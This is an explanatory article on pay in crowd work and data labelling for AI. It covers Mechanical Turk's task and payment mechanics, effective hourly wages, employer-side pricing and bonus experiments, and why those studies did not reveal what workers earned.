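# Pay in crowd work and data labelling: what workers earn, and why employer-side studies do not show it

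## How crowd work and data labelling are organised and paid

Crowd work is paid work that people pick up from an open online platform, usually one small task at a time. A large part of it is data labelling, such as typing out the total on a receipt, marking the cars in a photograph or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. AI companies use the results to train and test their systems, and they also buy labelling from contracting firms that recruit their own workers. Data workers are the people who do this work for AI by either route. Many are independent contractors, and on the platforms they mostly earn a piece rate, a fixed payment for each accepted task however long it takes.

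Piece rates make hourly pay hard to determine. Anyone can see that a task pays ten cents, but the hourly rate depends on how fast the worker goes, whether the buyer accepts the result, and how long the worker took to find the task. The buyer sees only some of this.

Most of the measurement comes from one platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside. More than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up, according to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, who was one of them. The tasks were mostly small. For the Pew Research Center, Hitlin (2016), in *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study*, went through one week of listings in December 2015 and found that 61% of the task groups paid ten cents or less per task. (That is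 a share of groups. A group could hold one task or thousands, so the share of individual tasks at that price may have been quite different.)

### A ten-cent task from posting to payment

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 photographs of till receipts and wants someone to type out the total on each. Reading information off pictures, often sales receipts, was the most common request in the week Hitlin studied, at 37% of task groups. On Mechanical Turk, the firm would have been a requester and each receipt a microtask, which Amazon called a "Human Intelligence Task" (HIT).

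The requester set nearly all the terms. Amazon's *create-hit* documentation has fields for the reward, the title and description, the number of workers who may do each task, how long the listing stays up, how many seconds a worker has to finish after accepting, and how long before submitted work is approved automatically. Amazon set no prices but charged the requester a fee on top of the reward. Its *Pricing* page puts the fee at 20% of the reward, plus another 20% for tasks to be done by ten or more people, with a minimum of one cent. A task with a ten-cent reward therefore cost the requester 12 cents per worker, or 14 cents if ten people were to do it. Because of the minimum fee, a task with a one-cent reward cost two cents.

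Requesters could also restrict who worked for them by attaching up to ten qualifications to a task, such as living in a certain country, passing a test, or having had more than 95% of past work approved. They could let unqualified workers view the task without accepting it, show them only the listing, or hide both. Getting qualified also took time, often without pay. Hara, Adams and colleagues logged the activity of 2,676 workers for *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), and their data include 23,268 tasks with a reward of zero, typically profile surveys and other qualification tasks.

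A worker browsing the site saw each task's title, description, reward and time allowed, and often a preview. The time allowed was a deadline and a poor guide to how long the task would take. Amazon told requesters that workers who thought the reward too low for the effort could skip the task, and workers had little other way to bargain. Hanrahan et al. (2021) describe the platform as giving workers minimal support in judging which tasks were worth doing. Workers made up for this themselves with forums and sites for rating requesters.

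Tasks went to whoever accepted first. Accepting a task reserved it for that worker and started a time limit, so workers often accepted several at once and did them one after another; 61% of the workers whom Hara and colleagues recorded had done this at some point. The worker could then submit an answer, let the time run out, or return the task. Returning a task did not harm the worker's rating, and Amazon's *FAQs* for workers recommended returning any task they could not complete correctly, but the worker was not paid for the time already spent on it.

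Once the worker submitted, the requester received the answer, the worker's ID, and the times of acceptance and submission. The gap between those times roughly measures how long the task took, but Amazon's *Retrieving results* guide warns that it may be too long, since workers sometimes step away from the computer. Accepting tasks in batches also lengthens it. The results covered only submitted work, and Amazon's *Assignment* page lists three possible statuses for each piece of work: submitted, approved and rejected. There was no status for returned work. Requesters could subscribe to notices of returns, according to Amazon's *Use Mechanical Turk notifications* guide, though Amazon says they most often used notices of submitted and finished work. None of the notices covered the time a worker spent looking for the task.

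The requester then approved or rejected the work. Approval released the reward to the worker and the fee to Amazon, and it followed automatically within 30 days if the requester did nothing. The requester could also add a bonus. Rejection cancelled the payment. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* required "good cause" for rejection, but Amazon was not a party to the transaction and took no responsibility for resolving disputes. A worker with a complaint had to write to the requester who had rejected the work. The agreement also made the answers the requester's property as soon as the worker had performed the task, with no exception for work the requester later rejected.

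In its guide *Approving and rejecting work*, Amazon advised requesters to reject work only when a worker was clearly making no effort, and not to penalise honest mistakes or misreadings of unclear instructions. Practice could be harsher. Silberman and Irani (2016), in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, describe a common set-up in which software gives the same task to two workers and, if they disagree, to a third. Only the two who agree are paid. In the receipts job, a careful worker would go unpaid whenever two others misread a smudged 7 in the same way. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, analysed 437 comments from workers on the participation agreement and found that rejection was a major risk. The causes of unfair rejections included badly designed tasks, unclear instructions and technical errors as well as malicious requesters. A rejected worker lost the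 ten cents and also ended up with a lower approval rate, which other requesters used as a qualification.

Approved payments went into an earnings balance. New workers could not withdraw anything until they had been active for at least ten days. Workers in the United States could choose a bank transfer or an Amazon gift card. Some workers abroad could have their earnings sent to a US bank account, and the rest could only receive the gift card.

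All of this depended on workers being legally classed as independent contractors, not as anyone's employees. By accepting the agreement, workers took responsibility for complying with the law, including any limits on working hours, and accepted that they would get no holiday pay, sick leave, insurance or compensation for injury. Their contractor status also allowed requesters to set a reward without checking it against a minimum wage. Workers for other data companies have disputed this status in court, but Mechanical Turk required workers to accept it to open an account.

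### Mechanical Turk's closure, and the other ways of buying data work

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. It had tried in 2018 to reposition the site as a labelling tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, and it stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026. In August it announced the full closure with little explanation. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* quotes a banner that refers only to "an assessment". Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject outstanding work, and Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) promised that any work left unreviewed would be approved automatically. Transaction histories stay available until January 28, 2027.

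The best-measured part of this labour market no longer exists, so researchers cannot repeat the measurements. Clients still buy data work through other channels, which pay differently.

Some AI developers have data labelled through outsourcing firms. Sama, for example, had staff in Nairobi label violent and sexual text for OpenAI in 2021 and early 2022. The client agrees a price with the firm, per hour or per labelled item, and the firm pays its workers out of that, commonly as a wage for a shift. Unlike crowd workers, workers on a shift are paid while they wait for the next item. However, staff at outsourcing firms generally don't know what the client pays, whereas workers on Mechanical Turk could see the requester's reward.

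Rating contractors supply people who score search results or chatbot answers against the client's written guidelines. GlobalLogic's raters, for example, have assessed the output of Google's Gemini models. Contractors usually pay by the hour, often for work at home, and may set a target time for each item. If the target is too short, the rater either rushes or works minutes that don't go on the timesheet.

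Expert marketplaces such as Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to write hard problems, model answers and marking schemes. They pay by the hour or by the project, at rates far above those typical of Mechanical Turk, but they don't promise steady hours. Applicants may go through interviews, tests and training before their first paid task, and then wait between projects.

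An hourly rate therefore doesn't determine what someone earns per hour worked. It covers some of the time within a task that would otherwise be unpaid, but not the unpaid time before and after it.

### The effective hourly wage

The effective hourly wage is the figure that can be compared across all these arrangements. It is total pay received divided by all hours worked, including unpaid time spent searching for tasks, waiting, qualifying, training, and working on tasks that are returned or rejected.

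Back to the receipts. The firm times the task at 40 seconds and offers ten cents. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a worker can do 90 receipts in an hour, and the firm calculates that it is paying $9.00 an hour. This is a standard sum. The automation company WorkFusion built it into its software for requesters, and WorkFusion's *Configure reward and execution time* manual has the requester do the task once against a timer to get the number of seconds. (The person who designed a task is presumably quicker at it than a stranger reading the instructions for the first time, so even the 40 seconds may be optimistic.)

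A worker who does take 40 seconds per receipt submits 60 receipts in 40 minutes. The firm rejects three. The worker also spends 15 minutes searching for tasks and 20 minutes on tasks they have to return.

- Pay: 57 approved tasks at $0.10 = $5.70
- Time: 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours
- Effective hourly wage: $5.70 / 1.25 = $4.56

That is about half of what the firm thinks it is paying. Rejections do little of the damage. On their own they bring $9.00 down to $8.55; adding the search time brings it to $6.22, and the returned tasks take it the rest of the way. If rejected tasks take as long as approved ones, the general relation is

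effective hourly wage = requester's figure × (1 − r) / (1 + u)

where r is the share of submitted tasks that the requester rejects and u is the unpaid time per minute spent on submitted tasks. Here r is 3/60 = 0.05 and u is 35/40 = 0.875, which gives 9.00 × 0.95 / 1.875 = 4.56. For this worker to make $9.00 an hour in fact, the firm would have to pay nearly 20 cents a receipt, assuming nothing else changed.

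The firm's arithmetic isn't obviously wrong. It didn't pay for three receipts, which took two minutes. The worker spent the other 35 unpaid minutes on the search page and on returned tasks, which may well have belonged to other requesters. The hourly rate falls from $9.00 to $4.56 when this unpaid time is counted, and the lower figure can't be calculated from the higher one without knowing r and u.

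It is also hard to measure u, because someone has to decide whether a worker spent a two-minute gap between tasks searching for work or taking a break, and how to count three tasks that a worker accepted at once and did in turn. Hara and colleagues therefore calculated wages in several ways and got somewhat different answers, though by every method the median worker they recorded, at around $2 an hour, earned much less than the invented worker here.

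Researchers can ask what a firm must pay to get 10,000 receipts typed out accurately by Friday, or what a person earns by typing them. They studied the first question for years before anyone had the data to answer the second at scale.

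## Studies made for the employer: prices, incentives and task design

Researchers who study pay from the employer's side treat it as a cost and look for the price or payment rule that gets a requester the most for the money. Much of their work consists of experiments on Mechanical Turk in which they were the requesters. They set the prices, so they knew what each task paid, and they could check how many tasks people did and how well.

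### Whether higher pay buys better work

In 2009 Mason and Watts, of Yahoo Research, published an experiment in which better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. The workers had to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The pictures were only two seconds apart, which made this hard when traffic was slow, according to a Penn Gazette report on a talk by Watts. The researchers divided the workers into groups paid at different rates, from one to ten cents per task.

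Mason and Watts suspected an anchoring effect, in which people judge an amount against the first figure they see. After the task, they had asked workers what pay would have been appropriate. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) report in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the answers were consistently above the actual pay and rose with it. Workers paid ten cents apparently felt underpaid much as workers paid one cent did, so the extra money gave them no reason to take more care.

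Yin and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. If every accepted task pays the same, a worker does best to make each one just good enough to be accepted and move on to the next, even if the flat price goes up.

Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, which pays only when the worker has finished a set amount. The quota produced better work for less money. This result is useful to requesters who care about accuracy per dollar, but a quota shifts some risk to workers, who earn nothing if they leave it unfinished.

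Other experiments on flat pay had conflicting results. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes one in which people labelled information about disasters, and higher pay sometimes made the labels less accurate. The organisers struggled to recruit enough people, so this is weak evidence. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, tested payment schemes that legal scholars could use to recruit survey participants on Mechanical Turk, and found that both the level and the structure of pay affected performance.

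### Bonuses for good work

A bonus that depends on quality gives workers a reason to do more than the acceptable minimum. Yin and colleagues tested how large such a bonus should be. They paid one cent per task plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. In one version, workers had to click a button that kept moving more than 400 times in three minutes. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each worker did two tasks in a row, and the analysis covers 100 workers for each of ten combinations of bonuses.

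The size of the bonus made no detectable difference to quality or effort when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks more than workers who stayed at 4 cents. When the bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, performance dropped by 64 clicks relative to workers who stayed at 32. These results fit the anchoring explanation, in which workers judge the second bonus against the first.

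The three-minute clicking task paid 20 cents an hour without the bonus, $1.00 with the smallest bonus and $6.60 with the largest. Average click counts were below 400 in all the groups with a constant bonus, so a typical worker may well have missed the bonus and earned 20 cents an hour. Yin and colleagues studied clicks and time spent, and didn't present the pay as hourly rates.

Their experiment had no group without a bonus, so it could not show whether offering one helps. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) included such a group in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 workers a base payment of 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 deliberately inserted spelling errors. One group was offered no bonus. Another received an extra $1 regardless of performance, and a third could earn the extra $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found.

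Both groups offered extra money found about 1.3 more errors on average than the group without it, so paying more improved the work here whether or not the extra money depended on quality. Pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, against $1.50 with the unconditional one, only because workers who missed the target didn't get the extra dollar. This average implies that about 47% of the group earned the bonus, while the others proofread the article for 50 cents.

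Ho and colleagues also told half the workers in each group that they were certain to be paid the base amount if they found even one error. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary payments on Mechanical Turk already depend on performance to some degree, because workers fear rejection. They put this into a formula for what a worker expects to gain from producing work of quality q:

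U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the effort the worker needs to reach quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about the chance of getting each payment. If a worker thinks careless work may be rejected, a higher base payment gives them a reason to work harder to secure it. The guarantee removes that reason, because work of almost any quality then earns the base payment.

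Workers' beliefs about how good their work has to be may also explain why Mason and Watts saw no gain from higher pay. Ho and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions in that experiment could have settled those beliefs. If they are right, workers do better work partly because they fear not being paid, and a requester who promises to accept honest attempts may have to spend more to get the same accuracy.

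The size of the bonus mattered up to a point. In a follow-up with 451 workers, a five-cent bonus on the 50-cent base did little, but workers found 1.4 more errors for each additional dollar of bonus. This helps explain earlier results. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen tested a quality bonus of only three cents on top of 30 and saw little improvement. The smallest bonus that Yin and colleagues offered was four times the base payment, so workers may already have been trying as hard as they were willing to.

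Bonuses also need a task in which trying harder helps. Ho and colleagues call such tasks effort-responsive, and test for this by checking whether people who spend longer on a task do it better. In proofreading, each extra minute went with 0.42 more errors found. A bonus also worked for comparing pairs of pictures, where extra time again went with better answers. It made no significant difference to transcribing handwriting, which workers already did with 95% accuracy, or to transcribing short clips of accented speech, where accuracy without a bonus was only 75%. Many workers probably couldn't make out the words however hard they listened. (This is a pattern across four tasks, and people who work slowly may differ from fast workers in other ways.)

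The 50-cent base payment was meant to give $6 an hour with reasonable effort, which implies five minutes of work. Tasks in the picture-comparison experiment took 8.8 minutes on average. At that speed, 50 cents comes to $3.41 an hour.

Shaw and colleagues got the most accurate ratings when they asked workers to predict what others would answer and paid them for correct predictions. This matters for data work without an answer key, such as choosing the better of two chatbot replies, because a requester can still pay a bonus for agreement with other raters. However, the bonus then goes to people who guess the common opinion, and a careful rater with a good reason to disagree loses it.

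Mechanical Turk workers surveyed in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that higher regular pay and bonuses both made them try harder, but they worried about whether bonuses would arrive. Unlike regular pay, a bonus never went through automatically and depended on the requester remembering or choosing to pay it. One respondent also warned that very high pay makes people rush to do as many tasks as possible before others take them. Careless work on highly paid tasks may therefore result from the limited supply of such tasks.

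In 2016, Ikeda and Bernstein tested the timing of payment using a mobile app that sent people short surveys. Paying in bulk after every ten tasks got more responses than paying after each one. They measured success by the number of tasks completed, so the result doesn't show whether the work was better.

### Perceived fairness as a cause of better work

In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) proposed that higher pay improves work when it makes workers feel fairly paid. The researchers offered 152 workers in the United States either $0.40 or $1.00 for the same job. They expected it to take eight minutes, so the planned rates were $3.00 and $7.50 an hour. Workers clicked a moving button for two minutes, did a reading task that checked whether they followed instructions, and then rated how fair the pay was. Afterwards, the researchers topped up the pay to $7.50 an hour.

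The better-paid group rated the fairness of their pay at 3.59 out of 5 on average, against 2.92 for the other group. Pay had no significant direct effect on performance in either task, and the better-paid group clicked slightly less. But in the clicking task, where the average was 147 clicks, workers who considered the pay fairer clicked more, by 5.6 clicks for each point on the scale. Ye and colleagues infer an indirect effect of pay on quality from the links between pay and fairness and between fairness and clicks. They found no such effect in the reading task.

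The evidence for this is weak. The researchers varied pay but not workers' sense of fairness, which they asked about only after the work was done. One statement workers rated was "My payment is justified given my performance". Someone who had just clicked very fast might agree with that for that reason, in which case performance affected the fairness rating rather than the reverse. The indirect effect was also only just statistically significant, with a test value of 1.98 against the usual cut-off of about 1.96.

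The planned hourly rates are doubtful too. An average of 1,130 seconds (nearly 19 minutes) passed between acceptance and submission. Some workers were presumably taking breaks or doing other tasks during that period, but if they spent even half the time working, the job took longer than eight minutes and paid less per hour than planned.

### The least that people will work for

Horton and Chilton, in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), estimated workers' reservation wages, the lowest hourly pay at which each person would do the task. They offered a payment that fell with every unit of work and observed when people stopped, because people who are asked directly have an incentive to name a high figure.

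The task was to click back and forth between two targets. After y units, a worker's total pay was

P(y) = P̄(1 − e^(−ky))

where P̄ is the most that anyone can earn from the task and k sets how quickly the payments shrink. The total keeps rising, but each unit adds less than the one before. A worker who cares only about the hourly rate continues as long as the next unit pays at least their reservation wage, and stops when it doesn't. The stopping point therefore puts the reservation wage between the rate for the last unit done and the rate for the first unit refused.

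In an invented example, a worker faces a maximum of 30 cents and k = 0.1, and stops after 20 units. Each unit takes ten seconds, a rate of 360 units an hour.

- Total after 19 units: 30 × (1 − e^(−1.9)) = 25.51 cents
- Total after 20 units: 30 × (1 − e^(−2.0)) = 25.94 cents
- Total after 21 units: 30 × (1 − e^(−2.1)) = 26.33 cents
- The 20th unit paid 0.427 cents, or $1.54 an hour, and the worker did it
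- The 21st unit would have paid 0.386 cents, or $1.39 an hour, and the worker refused

This worker's reservation wage is between $1.39 and $1.54 an hour, but they earned 25.94 cents in 200 seconds, an average of $4.67 an hour. The average was much higher because the early units paid so well, the first at a rate of over $10 an hour. So even within the experiment, the reservation wage does not measure what the worker earned.

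Horton and Chilton ran two experiments, with 92 and 198 people. One varied how long each unit took and the other varied the price. The median reservation wage was $1.38 an hour, so half the sample would do the clicking for that or less.

The experiments only partly supported the theory behind the estimate. Workers did more when the price was higher, as the theory predicts. But they didn't stop sooner when each unit took longer, although the theory predicts they would, because longer units lower the hourly rate. Horton and Chilton attribute this to "target earners", who work until they reach a particular sum. Many seemed to aim for multiples of five cents.

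Suppose the invented worker above wanted to earn 25 cents. They would pass that target on the 18th unit and stop, and the formula would give a reservation wage between $1.70 and $1.88. If each unit took 20 seconds instead of ten, the same worker would still stop after the 18th, but the estimate would halve to between $0.85 and $0.94. For people who work this way, the stopping point mainly reflects the target. Horton and Chilton kept the standard model anyway, since it predicted reasonably well in some cases and they had no ready replacement.

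The $1.38 figure became a benchmark for researchers who ran their own studies on Mechanical Turk. New requesters were sometimes advised to start below the expected reservation wage and raise the pay only if work came in too slowly. This method was designed to minimize spending, and it is sensible if that is the aim. Economists have since reused such experiments to estimate requesters' power over pay.

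Workers give much higher figures when asked. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, the median minimum for accepting a task was $12 an hour and the mean was $13.72. About 65% of respondents said they set their minimum to earn as much on Mechanical Turk as they could elsewhere. The two medians don't measure how reservation wages changed between 2010 and 2023, because the samples and tasks were different and people can state a minimum of $12 but accept less when little else is available. Inferring a minimum from when workers stop has its own bias, since someone who has already learned a task may carry on for a rate that would not have attracted them to it.

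### Pricing for a deadline

Workers differ in the lowest pay they will accept, so a requester who pays more attracts more workers and finishes sooner. Faridani, Hartmann and Ipeirotis (2011) therefore treated pricing as a trade-off between cost and completion time. In their model, workers arrive at random, at a rate that varies over time, and choose among the available tasks.

The receipts job shows the basic calculation. Suppose that 300 workers an hour see the listing, and that each one who accepts does 20 receipts. At ten cents, 10% of them accept, so the firm gets 600 receipts an hour and needs almost 17 hours for all 10,000. At 11 cents, 15% accept and the job takes about 11 hours. At 12 cents, 20% accept and it takes a little over eight. If the deadline is in 12 hours, the firm should pay 11 cents, the lowest of these prices that meets it, for a total of $1,100 before Amazon's fee.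 Paying 12 cents would cost another $100 to finish earlier than the firm needs.

In practice the firm can't know how many workers will turn up. Gao and Parameswaran, in *Finish them! Pricing algorithms for human computation*, therefore developed algorithms that change the price during the job to meet a deadline at the lowest total cost. A requester with plenty of time can start with a low price and raise it if the work falls behind schedule. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Predictable Job Completion Times* deals with large, regular requesters who want to know when each batch will be finished. It sets prices according to how busy the crowd is.

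The pay data in these methods are the price per task and how quickly workers accept the tasks. Ten cents counts as the right price if enough people accept it, whatever it comes to per hour. The same task could pay more on a quiet night than on a busy afternoon.

### Pricing within a budget

Singer and Mittal (2013), in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, tried to get as many tasks done as possible on a fixed budget. They let workers bid, which Mechanical Turk did not. Each worker named a price per task and the maximum number of tasks they would do.

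Suppose a requester has $10 and receives four bids:

| Worker | Price asked per task | Maximum number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cents | 50 |
| B | 6 cents | 60 |
| C | 8 cents | 40 |
| D | 20 cents | 100 |

The method sets a single price for everyone by going through the bids from the lowest up. It moves to the next bid only if, at that price, the budget would still cover all the tasks assigned so far and at least one more. At 8 cents, $10 buys 125 tasks, so A does 50, B does 60 and C does the remaining 15. At D's price the budget would buy only 50 tasks, so the method stops at 8 cents. A requester who knew everyone's minimum and paid each person exactly that would get 156 tasks. Singer and Mittal prove that the single price always buys at least half as many tasks as this ideal.

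Workers on the platform arrive one at a time, so the full method calculates the price from earlier bids and applies it to later arrivals. A worker's bid affects whether they get the work but not what it pays. Someone who would do the task for 4 cents can't get more by asking for 7, and may lose the job if the price turns out to be 6. The safest bid is therefore the lowest price they would accept. In simulations with real workers' bids, the method completed roughly half as many tasks as the ideal, and the price usually settled to within a cent or two after 16 to 32 bids.

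Singer and Mittal tested whether workers would otherwise bid strategically by paying successful bidders what they had asked for. In the group whose bids were all accepted, up to a spending limit for each worker, people raised their bids from round to round. In the group whose bids were all rejected, people lowered them, and almost everyone left within six rounds even though each bid earned three cents for taking part. Only 10 to 16 people remained in each group by the fourth round, so the later averages are unreliable. The early departures still suggest that people put a value on the time and trouble of trying for work, even when they are paid a little to try.

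Singer and Mittal had people estimate percentages from pie charts and found no significant correlation between the price a worker asked and their accuracy. The average error was also about the same with bidding (2.57 percentage points) as with a fixed price (2.59). A requester with tasks like these can therefore choose the lowest bidders without losing quality.

In *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, Singla and Krause study a similar problem, in which the requester learns what price to offer while staying within a budget. They mention workers' profits as well as the requester's benefit. In this sort of model, profit is the payment minus the least the worker would accept, so a worker who would accept very little can make a good profit on very low pay.

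### Designing the task

A requester can also get more for the same money by changing the task. In 2017 Jain and colleagues analysed more than 27 million microtasks from the records of a large marketplace. They judged a task's design by how much workers disagreed in their answers, how long they took, and how long it took for someone to pick up the task. Clearer tasks can help both requesters and workers. If better instructions cut the time per receipt from 60 seconds to 40, a worker paid ten cents per receipt earns more per hour, unless the requester cuts the price in proportion.

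The stated purpose of a task also affects how much work people do and how well they do it. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner asked about 2,500 workers to label medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, gave a second no explanation, and told a third that their labels would be thrown away. About 81% of the first group agreed to do the work, compared with 76% of the second and 72% of the third. The medical explanation led people to label more images without a significant gain in quality, so a requester with a good cause can get more labels without raising the price. Telling people that their labels would be thrown away made the labels worse but didn't change how many they did.

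Some requesters pay by the hour to remove the incentive to rush. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that hourly pay may make less difference than it seems to, because a labelling firm can charge by the hour and still run its workforce like a call centre, with productivity quotas that keep its prices competitive.

Paying by the task and setting quotas both require an estimate of how long an item should take. *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves* describes a way to measure this, tested on ten common kinds of task. The curve relates workers' errors to the time they have for the task, and the area under it measures effort in a way that closely matches how workers rank the tasks. One point on the curve gives the minimum time that most workers need to finish without a mistake, which requesters can use to set a price.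 This is better than the requester's own timing, but it is still a minimum. If the firm sets its price per receipt to pay $9.00 an hour at a minimum time of 40 seconds, a worker who takes a minute per receipt earns $6.00 an hour while typing.

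## Why employer-side studies do not show what workers earn

In the 2018 paper that presented their recordings of workers' activity, Hara and colleagues wrote that earlier quantitative studies had either taken the employer's perspective or described how the market behaved, and that data-driven research on the treatment of workers was missing. Their examples of employer-side work include several of the pricing and task-design studies described above, including those by Mason and Watts and by Jain and colleagues. For research on market behaviour, they cite a 2010 analysis of Mechanical Turk by Ipeirotis and a 2015 follow-up by Difallah and colleagues.

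Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues had already complained in *Being A Turker* (2014) that much of the research took the employer's side. They quoted an earlier summary of its aim by Silberman and others: "to get good data from workers, quickly and without paying much". They thought this focus had serious consequences, and pointed to Mechanical Turk's design, which favoured requesters. It is doubtful that the research led to that design, since the site is older than nearly all of it.

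Neither paper explains at length why researchers worked this way. Several reasons are plausible, some with much better evidence than others.

### Pay as a cost, measured by the task

The best-documented reason is in the models themselves, where pay is something to minimise. For the receipts job, the requester's total cost is

C = N × d × (1 + f)

where N is the number of receipts, d is the price of each and f is Amazon's fee as a share of the price. A worker's effective hourly wage is M / H, total pay over total hours. The price d affects both C and M, but H appears nowhere in the requester's sum. At 11 cents a receipt, the job costs $1,100 before the fee whether each receipt takes 40 seconds or 80. Typing pays $9.90 an hour in the first case and $4.95 in the second. The requester would notice the difference only if the slower task put off so many workers that the job fell behind.

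These studies also measure individual tasks, whereas a wage depends on a person's whole working day. A requester sees a worker only while the worker does that requester's tasks, which may take a few minutes. Hara and colleagues recorded workers doing tasks for 20,286 requesters, and the median requester accounted for only six of the recorded tasks, so even timing those six perfectly would reveal very little about anyone's week.

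A requester on Mechanical Turk could not have worked out workers' effective hourly wage, because Amazon's results files covered only work submitted to that requester. The working time missing from those files is part of the reason the average requester in Hara and colleagues' data paid $11.58 an hour while the median worker earned about $2.

However, requesters had enough information for a rougher figure. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) points out that some researchers used the task times that Mechanical Turk supplied. Any requester could have divided the reward by the time and published an hourly rate for their own task. This would have been an imperfect measure of earnings, but it would have let readers see when a task paid $2 an hour. Most papers didn't include even that, so requesters' limited information can't fully explain why their studies don't show what workers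 earn.

### Who holds the records

Hara and colleagues mainly blame a lack of adequate data. Amazon had to track who accepted, submitted or returned each task to run the site, so it presumably had much of the data they needed, but outside researchers had to find a substitute.

The researchers used Crowd Workers, a browser extension that showed workers the hourly rates of tasks and logged their activity. Workers chose whether to install it, and very experienced workers may not have bothered, in which case the sample would miss some of the highest earners. The researchers learned whether requesters had approved or rejected the work for only 29.6% of the recorded tasks. They didn't know why people returned tasks, and they had no information on the workers' ages, locations or other circumstances.

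Amazon's own logs would have solved only some of these problems. Researchers would still have had to guess which gaps between tasks were work, and if someone worked on two platforms, each platform's records would show only part of their day.

Better access might not have led to research on earnings anyway. Jain and colleagues had a marketplace's own records, including how long workers took, and used them to study task design. Hara and colleagues name that study as one in which the hourly wage is missing. (The company that supplied the records may have preferred questions about design, but that is a guess.)

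Access is harder still at the outsourcing firms that label data for AI companies. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports that industry secrecy hides labour relations there, and relies on a questionnaire that researchers ran as part of a project with workers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) instead uses the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If a firm logs shifts and task times under each worker's name, these requests could produce better records than a questionnaire can.

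### Researchers as employers

Many researchers who study crowd work also pay for it. Shmueli and colleagues reviewed all 6,776 papers accepted by three leading language technology conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 703 that used crowd workers. Mechanical Turk supplied 80% of this work. Researchers used to hire linguistics students or trained annotators for such jobs, and Shmueli and colleagues list lower cost first among the reasons for the switch to crowd workers.

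Researchers had a financial interest in cheap labelling, but no one has shown that this led them to avoid asking about wages. That explanation is inferred from their position, and at least one case fits it poorly. Chris Callison-Burch, one of Hara's co-authors, had co-written a paper on using Mechanical Turk to create speech and language data, so he was part of the research community that bought this labour. He later created the Crowd Workers extension, which measured how badly the work paid. *Responsible Research with Crowds* (2018), by Silberman and colleagues, also addressed researchers as employers and called on them to pay crowd workers at least the minimum wage.

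Two less deliberate causes have some support. The first is that some researchers doubted that people did these tasks for the money. Workers in most surveys named pay as their main motive, but Martin and colleagues describe one study that attributed this to social desirability bias (the tendency to give answers that make a good impression) because the pay seemed too low to be the real motive. Martin and colleagues read a workers' forum for more than 200 hours and found that its members plainly treated the tasks as paid work.

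Research ethics rules also did not guarantee an outside check on pay. In the United States, a university review board must approve most research on human subjects, which the rules define as people about whom a researcher obtains information. Researchers commonly assumed that someone who labels sentences is not a subject, because the study is about the sentences. Only 14 of the 703 papers mention a review board. In many of the other projects, probably nobody outside the research team had to look at what the workers were paid.

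### How often papers report pay

Several groups have checked how often researchers disclose what they paid for labels, and the early checks found little disclosure. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger et al., 2019) examined machine-learning papers that used Twitter data. None of the papers that employed crowd workers mentioned compensation, although some that used other labellers, such as students, did.

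Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, took a random sample of 200 papers from many disciplines, published between 2013 and 2018. Of these, 45 used new human labels, and 31 of the 45 (69%) gave no information on compensation. In the rest, the labellers were volunteers or were credited as authors, so none of the papers reported a payment in money. This is weak evidence about crowd workers, since none of the 45 mentioned using a crowd work platform, though 19 did not identify the labellers.

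Researchers who report pay often give it per item. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (2019) found that 39% of papers gave a payment per annotation, usually ten cents or less, and only 3% gave an hourly rate. Another 34% didn't mention wages, and the remaining 24% used volunteers. In language research, Shmueli and colleagues found that only 122 of the 703 papers they reviewed (17%) discussed payment, including those that only said it was ethical, and many gave the cost per task or for the whole dataset. Per-task prices and dataset totals help other researchers plan a budget, but they don't show what workers earned per hour.

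Reporting has since improved. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Each task is a whole labelling job with its own instructions, and a paper may contain several.

| What papers reported about pay | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
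| The work was unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| The work was paid, with a specific rate | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| The work was paid, without a specific rate | 10.3% | 16.2% |

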